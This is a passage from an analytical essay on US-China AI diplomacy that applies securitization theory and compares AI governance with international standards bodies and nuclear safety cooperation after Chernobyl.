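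When Hansen wrote in 2012, this form had almost disappeared from scholarship. The Cold War was over, and the war on terror left no room for recognizing the enemy as legitimate. The rivalry between the United States and China has brought back the conditions for this form, because both governments are powerful, expect to compete for a long time and want to avoid disaster.

The 2026 record fits this form best. Bessent said the competition would continue and presented the dialogue as protection against misunderstandings. The leaders also tried to show recognition of each other. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese version of September lists "respect" before fairness and reciprocity. The term "detente" has also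 returned, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) refers to a "fragile US-China detente".

The fit is imperfect, because officials never stopped talking about AI as a security matter. The clearest agreement of the year concerns military operations. When Bessent announced it in an interview, he also called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. So far, the talks have calmed relations between the two governments much more than the way either one talks about AI.

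Hansen objects that change through stabilization is conservative. Western governments that respected the security interests of Eastern European rulers also helped those rulers stay in power, and the people living under them could reasonably ask why they should suffer for a gradual strategy. Wæver knew that critics could accuse him of defending the status quo, and replied that political change was only possible in an atmosphere of détente. With AI, the status quo is two countries building more powerful systems as fast as they can. A dialogue that makes this race less likely to end in an accidental war could also make the race easier to continue, because each government can tell worried citizens that it is talking to the other side.

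Wæver's defense can still apply to AI. Opponents of regulation in Washington often argue that any American rule would hand the lead to China. If relations became calmer, that argument would be less persuasive, and legislators could impose testing or limits that they now reject, much as détente gave dissidents more room. This has not yet happened with AI. Trump used the argument about American leadership against new guardrails in the same month he agreed to the dialogue.

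Stabilization can also break down. Hansen mentions the issue of Hungarian minorities in neighboring countries, which receded in the 1990s but flared up again in early 2011, after Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad and Slovakia objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would stay out of trouble while both men remained in power. He meant this as reassurance, but it suggests that much of the calm depends on the two of them. Xi seemed aware of the problem. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said concrete action was the key to keeping up the momentum, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan.

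### Replacement

Replacement means that one issue leaves the security agenda while another takes its place. Hansen's main example is Turkey, which improved its relations with Syria and Iran during the 2000s. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found that the old hostility faded while northern Iraq was becoming a security issue. Andreas Behnke argues that a new issue always replaces the old one, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. Hansen does not rule that out, but she presents it as one position among several.

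For AI, the new common enemy could be criminals and terrorists who misuse the technology. Washington and Beijing already cooperate on this basis in drug enforcement. In the September list, the Chinese government recorded that the two countries' drug enforcement agencies had recently solved several cases involving new psychoactive substances together and caught dozens of suspects. Under a similar program for AI, they could warn each other about stolen models, trace groups that use AI for fraud or hacking, and compare which biological requests their companies refuse. Neither government would have to call the other harmless, as long as each worried more about the criminals and terrorists.

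The two governments would find it harder to cooperate against misuse of AI than against drug trafficking. A trafficker is an outlaw in both countries, and neither government loses military strength when the police arrest one. The tools that a hacker would misuse come mostly from American and Chinese companies that their governments want to succeed. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which makes it difficult to keep the models from criminals anywhere. A serious joint campaign would have to restrict those releases, which Beijing would see as commercially and politically damaging. American companies would have to tell a Chinese counterpart how attackers had got around their safeguards, and that information would also be useful to a Chinese attacker. In his remark about cyberattacks, Bessent described misuse as a problem with Chinese models, so the new threat of misuse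 reinforced the old threat from China.

The new enemy could also be the AI itself. If both governments feared losing control of their own systems, they would share an enemy other than each other. This is close to macrosecuritization, the presentation of a danger as a threat to all of humanity. Some of the 2026 statements lean this way. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, and Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command. But ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a report from the September summit, notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so one of the two leaders does not accept that this common enemy exists.

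Hansen asks whether a replacement threat changes the logic or just exchanges one enemy for another. She takes her better case from Wæver, who thinks that European countries came to fear their own past, with its wars, and that this made them examine their own conduct and made it harder for them to treat one another as threats. A fear of uncontrolled AI might have a similar effect, because the systems are in American and Chinese laboratories and each government would have to examine its own. A fear of terrorists would not put that pressure on them. It would probably lead to more surveillance and give each government a reason to build better AI for its own police and army. The two governments could agree more easily to fear terrorists, but a shared fear of AI would do more to restrain development.

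### Rearticulation

Rearticulation, the most ambitious form, takes an issue out of security by offering a political solution to the threats and grievances behind it, so that no conflict remains in the background. Hansen's example, from a study by Kristian Åtland, is the Murmansk Initiative of 1987. In a speech in that Arctic port, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev set out to move non-military matters in the region, such as scientific research and environmental protection, from his country's national security agenda back to normal politics. He was also recasting the whole conflict with the West. Hansen also cites the border between Denmark and Germany, over which the two countries fought in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side settled the matter so thoroughly that hardly anyone disputes it today.

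To rearticulate AI, the United States and China would have to resolve the grievances that make each fear the other's AI. China objects to American chip controls, which it regards as an attempt to hold back its development. The United States worries that China could use American chips and methods to strengthen its armed forces. China also has something to bargain with, since it proposed its own export controls on AI technology in October 2026. The two countries would have to agree on which chips and techniques each may buy, and on how each could be sure that the other was not using them to prepare a decisive military advantage.

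In the months before the Beijing summit, the two governments made a small start when Washington allowed sales of the H200 and Beijing suspended its mineral controls. They did not keep moving in that direction. By November the Commerce Department was closing off rented computing power abroad, and Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, considered farm trade far easier to advance than AI or chip controls and thought the leaders might start with easy subjects to build trust. The talks would then begin with those subjects and move later to AI and chip controls, where the rearticulation would have to happen.

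Hansen warns that even successful cases are less friendly than they look. Gorbachev acted partly because the Soviet economy and political system were failing, and Germany accepted the referendum after losing a world war. In each case one party was too weak to continue the old contest. This precedent is discouraging for AI because neither government thinks it has lost. Bessent believes the United States is ahead, and China is still spending to catch up. If rearticulation usually requires one side to have lost, calmer language will not bring it about.

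She also doubts that any settlement is final, since politicians can always revive an old conflict, and she asks whether a settlement has dealt with the underlying grievances or only stopped people from mentioning them. An AI agreement that exchanged chip sales for a few safety promises could easily fail this test. It might satisfy Nvidia and the Chinese companies that want its chips without reducing the danger from the most advanced systems, and it might even increase that danger, because more chips in more laboratories would speed up development.

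### Silencing

Silencing happens when an issue disappears from discussions of security without entering ordinary politics. Hansen takes an example from Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after its civil war. International organizations and their local partners treated male former fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for programs to return them to civilian life. The organizations described female former fighters as victims, such as abducted girls or domestic workers. Because nobody presented these women as a security problem, they received much less money and attention than the men.

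Hansen thinks this form stretches the theory the most. The Copenhagen School defined desecuritization as a move into open bargaining, but this form involves no bargaining. If every subject that goes unmentioned in security debates counted as desecuritized, the word would cover nearly everything. She keeps the case because the authorities had treated a group the women belonged to as a security matter during the war, so their absence afterwards was an active exclusion.

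By the same test, catastrophic AI risk is a candidate for silencing. American and Chinese scientists had warned of extinction for several years, and the Biden administration's rules had addressed dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, the two governments' sentences on AI mentioned only "risks and benefits", a phrase that names no particular danger. Trump's dismissals go further in the same direction. But the silence is far from complete, because the official agenda still includes some measures against catastrophic risk. Xi raised security risks and human control in Shenzhen, and Bessent's plans include testing models before release.

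The incident channel may silence more than the vocabulary does, because it covers only things that have gone wrong, such as a model that escapes its operators' control or an AI-assisted cyberattack that one government wrongly blames on the other. Training a far more powerful system according to plan is not an incident. If most of the danger lies in such planned work, officials could run the channel well for years without ever discussing it.

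Hansen allows that silence can sometimes help. When an issue is so charged that any open debate would push it back into emergency politics, she suggests that removing it from politics for a time could serve as a "strategic time-out". She imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS, after which officials could manage the disease as a technical matter and keep its budget out of political fights. Advocates of an engineering approach to AI often hope AI can be managed in a similar way. The presidents seem to have taken a small time-out in Shenzhen, where, Bessent said, the recent spying allegations around Nvidia did not come up. Beijing had already called those allegations groundless, and an argument about them could have taken over the meeting.

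But Hansen's account of Yugoslavia shows the danger of this approach. After the Second World War, the communist government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians used those memories to rally their supporters against the other group. A danger that officials keep quiet about remains, and the people who raise it later may be those who gain most from public anger. If, after years of reassurance, the public first learned about uncontrolled AI from an accident in another country's laboratory, politicians could easily turn the public's fear against that country.

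### Why a government cannot announce that AI is no longer a threat

Hansen argues that a government cannot desecuritize an issue by declaring the threat over, because the declaration is itself talk about threats. This also applies to rival governments. In her view, rivals become harmless to each other by treating each other as harmless, not by first agreeing that neither is a threat and then no longer talking about security.

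Bessent came close to making the kind of declaration Hansen thinks cannot work. After announcing the military agreement he said, "there's nothing to do with competition when it says that both sides agree", but in the same conversation he defended the American lead over dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official reading the interview would learn that one subject was supposedly outside the competition, and also how large the competition was. The agreement on the term "super intelligence" has a milder version of this problem. The White House announced that both countries would use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

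Institutions make declarations weaker still. Hansen notes that a security measure can become so established that nobody needs to justify it any more. The American chip controls work like this to some extent. Officials process license applications and add companies to lists whatever tone the president adopts at a summit, and a change of tone would not by itself remove any rules. Hansen also describes politicians who deliberately moderate their language but change nothing else, for example by saying that migrants would be "better helped in their own environments" while keeping border controls as harsh as before. A foreign government has good reason to suspect the same of polite language about AI, and to look at the export rules to find out what the other side really thinks.

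An adviser who tells a government to call AI danger an engineering problem so that China will cooperate is giving a security reason for avoiding security talk. If the advice is published, as in a think-tank paper, the Chinese government can read it too and may conclude that the engineering talk is a tactic in the rivalry. Similarly, many in Washington already read Chinese offers of cooperation as attempts to slow American companies down. A deliberate framing therefore seems most likely to work when the people who use it have their own reasons to think in those terms, as engineers and safety inspectors do, and when practical measures match the words.

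The AI dialogue could still become that kind of practice. On September 29 a Chinese government spokesperson said that China was willing to continue exchanges through it, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If officials regularly used the incident channel for minor events, such as a model behaving unexpectedly in a test or a false alarm in a data center, they would learn what a normal message looks like and whom to call, much as governments do under the treaties on reporting nuclear accidents. If the channel stayed silent until a real emergency, the first warning would come from a rival with no record of honest reports, and the officials who received it would have to decide within hours whether to believe it.

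## Technical standards bodies as a channel between rivals

American and Chinese engineers were agreeing on technical details of AI years before their presidents started an official dialogue about it in 2026. They do this in committees that write international standards, which are published definitions, test methods and procedures that companies follow voluntarily. A president may call AI danger an engineering problem as a tactic, but many committee members are engineers, so if technical framing helps rivals cooperate anywhere, it should help in these committees.

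The main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, belongs to two organizations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the parent committee, JTC 1, decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok and appointed an American to chair it, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. By 2025, 49 countries were full voting members and more than 800 experts took part. A Chinese engineer leads its group on computational methods, and an American leads the one on data. JTC 1, which covers all of information technology, met in Chengdu in November 2025 and in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among its members at the São Paulo meeting.

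### From proposal to published standard

A standard begins as a proposal, and the committee's participating countries have three months to vote on it. According to ISO, a simple majority must approve it, and at least five countries must actively support it and nominate experts. These experts form a working group and write drafts until they agree. Formally they act independently rather than as national delegates, although many work for companies with a stake in the result.

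The participating countries comment on the draft, and once they reach consensus, every ISO member gets 12 weeks to vote on it. Standards Norway explains that the text passes if two-thirds of the participating countries are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. An approved draft then goes to publication unless the committee's leaders want another ballot.

Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can impose or block a text alone. If all 49 participating countries in SC 42 voted, a draft would need 33 votes in favor. But ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, which encourages committees to choose wording that nobody will oppose. This makes it easier for rivals to agree but harder to adopt strict limits. Countries can also accept losing a vote more easily because they don't have to use the resulting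 standard.

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers how an organization manages its AI, much as the older ISO 9001 covers how a factory manages quality. The standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires a company's top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and how they could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct its failures. Outside auditors can then certify that it meets these requirements.

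The company makes the most important decisions itself, including setting the criteria for which risks are acceptable. An annex lists recommended safeguards, but the company may omit some if it records its reasons. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. This approach is very different from Corry's idea of risk as a condition that makes harm possible, and from a safety margin that is kept even when it is expensive.

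The standard covers an organization's policies and procedures, not the details of particular AI applications (ISO 2023). It therefore contains no test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and no level of capability at which a developer has to stop. Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and has since released much more capable models.

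### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but customers such as hospitals and ministries can make it hard to avoid by buying AI only from certified suppliers. In 2025 SC 42 published requirements for the auditors who issue the certificates, which gives a buyer in one country some reason to trust a certificate from another. In the United States, a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical.

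National standards bodies can also adopt the text as their own, as China's did in 2024. The European standards organization CEN approved it unchanged on March 13, 2026, and the standards bodies of 34 countries then had until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies in those countries are still free to ignore it, but legislators and judges now have a ready-made text to refer to. Separate European standards will support the EU's AI Act.

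The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires governments that regulate products to base their rules on the relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. Peru won a case against the European Union over this in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one that Peru sold, if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific".

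ISO lists the WTO among the organizations that work with SC 42, so a link between AI standards and trade law is plausible. That link could even work against safety, because if the only international standard lets companies set their own limits, a country with stricter rules for AI products might have to defend those rules against a complaint. But the country would have a good defense, since the agreement recognizes national security and the protection of human health as legitimate purposes.

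### The functionalist hope

The hope that technical work can bring rivals together is older than AI. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany argued that governments unwilling to give up their sovereignty to a world federation would still share particular tasks, such as running railways, shipping and aviation, because they needed each other to do them well, and that over time this sharing would make war less attractive. Political scientists call this approach functionalism.

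Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), described how cooperation could spread from one field to another, which he called spillover. After six European governments created a common market for coal and steel, differences in transport charges and taxes distorted it, so companies and trade unions began to ask for common policies in those areas too.

Spillover in AI might begin with engineers agreeing on what "robustness" means and then on how to test for it. Laboratories in both countries could compare results, and governments that came to trust the tests could refer to them when setting limits. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a precedent from the Cold War. The United States shared technology for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because a Soviet accident would have endangered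 Americans too. Earlier contact between specialists helped make this possible, and the lack of such contact got in the way when Washington considered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The precedent is only partial, because the Soviet Union did not have to give up any weapons to make its arsenal safer.

Functionalism met a serious objection after France, under Charles de Gaulle, boycotted meetings of European ministers for half of 1965 and the spread of cooperation stalled. Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that integration worked in low politics, the technical and economic matters that governments do not think affect national survival, but not in defense and foreign policy. Governments can also move a subject from one category to the other, so a committee on AI testing could be in low politics one year and a matter of national security the next, even if its work did not change.

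### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for what the two countries already agree on. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, official standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and labeled 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance, using categories adapted from Georgetown University. They then graded the overlap on each subject, and the table gives their grades.

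| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
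| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

American and Chinese policies overlap most on subjects that cost little. Both governments want products that work, and both like to convene experts. The policies overlap little on liability and on controls over inputs, which could cost developers a great deal. Licensing and registration are a partial exception, but the two countries meant different things by them. The American documents asked developers to report their largest models, while the Chinese ones made companies register algorithms that can influence or mobilize the public.

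The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities also masks a large difference. Biden's 2023 order was concerned with how much an AI model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would provide information on hazardous chemicals, and classified such information as forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography. China's cybersecurity standards committee mentioned AI help with chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 standard, but dropped the reference from a later draft.

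Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how consistently their researchers applied the labels, though two of them graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion. A more serious limitation is that 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch, many from Biden's revoked order, so the results describe an overlap with an administration that has since left office. Siddiqui and colleagues still expect some continuity, especially in American participation in standards bodies.

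One proposal is for ISO or a similar body to host talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. Governments would discuss national security matters separately. This is a sensible way to keep the channel between engineers open, but the talks would exclude biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models, which are among the strongest reasons for wanting restraint that requires sacrifice.

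### What the unofficial dialogues kept going

Experts have discussed those harder subjects in unofficial dialogues, known as Track II. The longest-running one on AI brings together the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two institutions have held 14 rounds since October 2019. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, where they tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control" and discussed misuse of AI by non-state groups (CISS, 2026).

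American and Chinese delegations to a dialogue on the digital economy also discussed chips, AI and mobile networks in October 2025 and wrote joint recommendations for their governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *Consensus Agreement*, 2025). *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, on one steering committee. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Their latest warning was that non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

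Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that such research contacts survived Washington's turn away from AI safety because they did not depend on political sponsorship. Private foundations fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whereas climate cooperation relied on presidents and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. Brookings and Tsinghua have published a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, updated in January 2026, but Li acknowledges that no mechanism carries those definitions into the work of NIST. Li proposes that both countries appoint people to link the dialogues with their national standards bodies.

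R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust, and that governments have "total deniability" about its results. That deniability is probably why they tolerate the dialogue, but it also means neither government has to act on what the experts agree on.

Political disputes also get into expert documents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led the group that wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China. The report calls for widely accepted governance frameworks and standards as early as possible. It also criticizes countries that use export controls to gain strategic advantage, and attributes this to a "zero-sum game mindset". Readers in Washington would easily recognize this as criticism of the United States.

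### When a standard becomes a security dispute

A dispute over wireless internet is a warning against the functionalist hope that technical cooperation will lead to political cooperation. In 2003 the Chinese government announced that every wireless device sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security method. The encryption was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with Chinese companies chosen by the government. China had a valid technical argument, since Wi-Fi's original encryption was known to be weak. But the rule would also have given Chinese companies access to their competitors' designs, and Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China if the rule took effect.

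Senior members of the Bush administration, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to the Chinese government to object, and in April 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely. It then asked ISO and the IEC to make WAPI an international standard. The rival proposal came from the IEEE, the American-based engineering society behind Wi-Fi. Chinese delegates walked out of a meeting in 2005, and in 2006 the national bodies approved the IEEE's method and rejected WAPI. Chinese representatives accused the IEEE of unethical lobbying. The vote did not end the dispute or bind China, and Chinese regulators later made phone manufacturers include WAPI alongside Wi-Fi.

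A security measure discouraged some American companies from taking part in standards work in 2019. That May, the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which stops American companies from sending a listed company certain technology without a license. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees writing standards for 5G mobile networks. American companies could not tell whether explaining an idea in front of them counted as an illegal export, so some told their engineers to hold back or stay away. The IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed this within days after protests from Chinese scientists and clarification from the Commerce Department.

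The restriction kept American engineers quiet, which gave Huawei more room to shape the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies share technology with Huawei for standards work, explaining that it did not want to give up American leadership to China. The Biden administration later widened the exemption to other listed companies.

The exemption covers only less sensitive technology, which could matter for AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, to the Entity List. An American engineer can probably discuss with Zhipu how to label AI-generated images, but would need legal advice before explaining how to test a model for biological weapons capabilities.

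Disputes at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are more openly political, because governments do the voting. The ITU, which European states founded in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, is now a UN agency. In 2012 the United States and more than 50 other countries refused to sign a revised ITU treaty that they feared would give governments more control over the internet. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules by which computers exchange data. They presented it as engineering for future applications, while Western critics thought it would help governments control who could connect. It never became an ITU standard. In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, defeated a Russian candidate for secretary-general by 139 votes to 25. Many governments treated the race as a choice between two visions of the internet.

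### Could a standards body set a limit that hurts?

Participants in AI standards work have given up very little. Companies pay for audits and engineers' travel because customers ask for certificates and because companies that stay away leave the drafting to their competitors. Neither the United States nor China has slowed development of a model or given up a military capability because of an SC 42 document. In other fields, too, no ISO or IEC standard appears to have stopped a major power from building something it considered strategically important.

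The ITU has done a little better with radio waves, which it governs by treaty. At a 2019 conference, governments had to decide how much stray energy 5G transmitters could emit near the frequency at which weather satellites detect water vapor. The United States had already set a loose limit at home and sold licenses for the nearby frequencies for about $2 billion. European governments and meteorologists wanted a much stricter limit. The conference agreed on a limit between the two, which will tighten in 2027, and American regulators later moved to adopt it. Companies had to use better filters and lost some flexibility. The United States accepted this partly because American weather scientists also wanted protection, and partly because every country relies on others to respect the same treaty. The agreement didn't depend on having an enemy, but the harm was easy to measure and the sacrifice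 was modest.

Bank regulators imposed a larger cost in 1988, when the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from wealthy countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. This was expensive for Japanese banks, which held little capital. The debt crisis of the early 1980s had frightened American legislators, who also disliked seeing American banks lose business to less cautious foreign ones. American and British regulators had already agreed on a common approach, and Japanese banks needed access to New York and London. The committee set the number, but Japan accepted it partly because it feared losing that access.

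A limit on frontier AI would be harder to reach through standards bodies. SC 42's plan describes its work as helping to speed up the responsible adoption of AI. The plan lists "Potential AGI related topic" only for five or more years ahead, in the group led by the Chinese engineer. Governments do not seem to be in a hurry to set limits either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one of the 2026 meetings, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

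There is more scope for shared methods. SC 42 has started projects on testing AI systems and on reporting AI incidents, and the United States and China have an incident channel but no public definition of an incident. RAND recommends incident reporting as a relatively safe subject for cooperation, since China already requires it in its AI regulations and Americans could learn from the experience. It is more cautious about technical work, because a test of how well a model conducts cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Rivals therefore have the most reason to keep secret the tests that would matter most for limiting dangerous models. If Washington and Beijing decided to forbid the release of models above some level of danger, they would need a common way to measure it, and standards engineers could help develop one. The decision would have to come from governments, which can close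 their markets to companies that break the rule.

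## Nuclear safety cooperation after Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test, and it exploded. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles on a colleague's shoes, and Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation. The accident could easily have become another Cold War quarrel, but that August Soviet engineers spent a week explaining it to their Western counterparts. Within eight years, governments had agreed on rules for reporting accidents and reviewing each other's power plants. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer nuclear safety as a model for AI, and it is probably the best precedent for treating a catastrophic danger as an engineering problem. But the agreements required little of governments, and the most dangerous reactors closed for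 other reasons.

### An accident becomes an engineering problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. Its director general, Hans Blix, visited Moscow in May 1986, and the Soviet government agreed to share information. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the agency's board decided on May 21 to call a meeting of safety experts. About 500 experts from more than 50 countries came to hear a Soviet delegation of 28, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*.

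The meeting went well because nobody used it to condemn the Soviet system. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, was pleased with the atmosphere of "solidarity, rather than criticism", as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*. Blix said in closing that the experts had not discussed "whether the risks connected with nuclear power are unacceptably high", because nobody had asked them to. When a technology's dangers are framed as an engineering problem, rivals can usually discuss how to run it safely as long as they leave aside whether anyone should run it.

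Western experts praised the Soviet account as frank, and so did Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986), but the account left out the main cause. Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. The water that cools an RBMK also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so when the water boils away, the power rises. Control rods absorb neutrons too, and lowering them should stop the reaction. But these rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators lowered them from the top of the core, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and briefly raised the power. The final surge began after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods.

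Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, described the concealment in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. In May and June 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, examined 13 possible explanations and upheld only the one involving the rods. The institute then prepared the report for Vienna, which blamed the operators and accused them of breaking some rules that didn't exist until after the accident. Steinberg assumes that the ministry behind the design, which also built the Soviet nuclear arsenal, persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. Western nuclear companies had little reason to object, because blaming reckless Soviet operators implied that a similar accident was unlikely in the West.

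In 1991, a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator led by Steinberg exposed the flaw, and INSAG, the IAEA's group of safety advisers, corrected its account the following year. The international record had been wrong about the most important fact for six years. The Soviet government had started fixing the reactors within weeks of the accident, for example by limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods, so it was willing to make its reactors safer while it misled the experts in Vienna.

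### Notification, inspection visits and a severity scale

The British delegate Gittus (1986) noted in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that IAEA officials had drafted schemes for reporting accidents and sending help before the experts met in August. Governments adopted both as treaties on September 26, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to immediately report an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The Convention on Assistance lets a state ask for equipment and experts through the IAEA.

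Governments gave up secrecy only over events that neighbors could often detect anyway. They do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may. No one can force a state to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a reprocessing plant that once made plutonium for bombs. Russia denied that the plant was the source.

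After the accident, INSAG also introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, and in 1991 defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that make people in an organization give safety the attention it deserves, ahead of other goals. At first the term fitted the account that blamed careless operators. After the correction, INSAG also applied it to the designers, who had known about dangerous features of the reactor for years, and to the regulators, who had been too weak to stop them. Steinberg thinks economics always took priority over safety in Soviet decisions about the RBMK, because Soviet factories could easily make its parts and nuclear power freed oil and gas for export.

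In May 1989, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow. Engineers from other companies, including foreign ones, visit a plant, watch how people work and report to its managers in confidence. Few governments would give foreign competitors similar access to their laboratories. The companies had a common interest in preventing accidents, since an accident at one plant could turn voters against all of them, and they rarely sold electricity to the same customers.

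In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The scale helps officials explain events to the public. It applies only to civil facilities. Officials can get a rating badly wrong at first. Japan initially rated the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns, at 4. It raised the rating to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began.

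### Peer review, and the limit states refused

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only land-based civil power plants, according to Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026). Member states must have an independent regulator, put safety first and prepare for emergencies. They must also review their older reactors, improve them where reasonably practicable and plan to close any they can't make safe enough. But they may consider their energy needs and the economic effects when timing a closure, so a government that wants to keep an old reactor can use these to justify a delay.

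The main instrument is peer review every three years. Each state writes a report on its own nuclear safety, and the others send questions. The states then meet in groups that mix countries with large nuclear programs and countries with none, and each group agrees by consensus on each state's good practices and problems. At the tenth review, in April 2026, 87 of the 98 members took part. They had sent each other 5,481 written questions and left 79 unanswered, according to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Thirteen members submitted no report, and 33 asked no questions.

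Peer review resembles what Corry calls riskification. It involves no enemy and has no end date, and every state is supposed to work on the weaknesses of its own plants. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, says that the process may have raised standards but that nobody can quantify its success. Japan declared in its 2010 report that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention, and the Fukushima accident came a few months later. No one had the power to make Japan meet its obligations, and Hibbs thinks it had fallen short of them, especially on independent regulation and on where to put reactors.

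After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA reviews and safety standards compulsory, but China, India and the United States refused to accept such an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland instead proposed an amendment to the convention that would have required designers to aim to avoid releases that contaminate land around a plant for a long time. Its final sentence added that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

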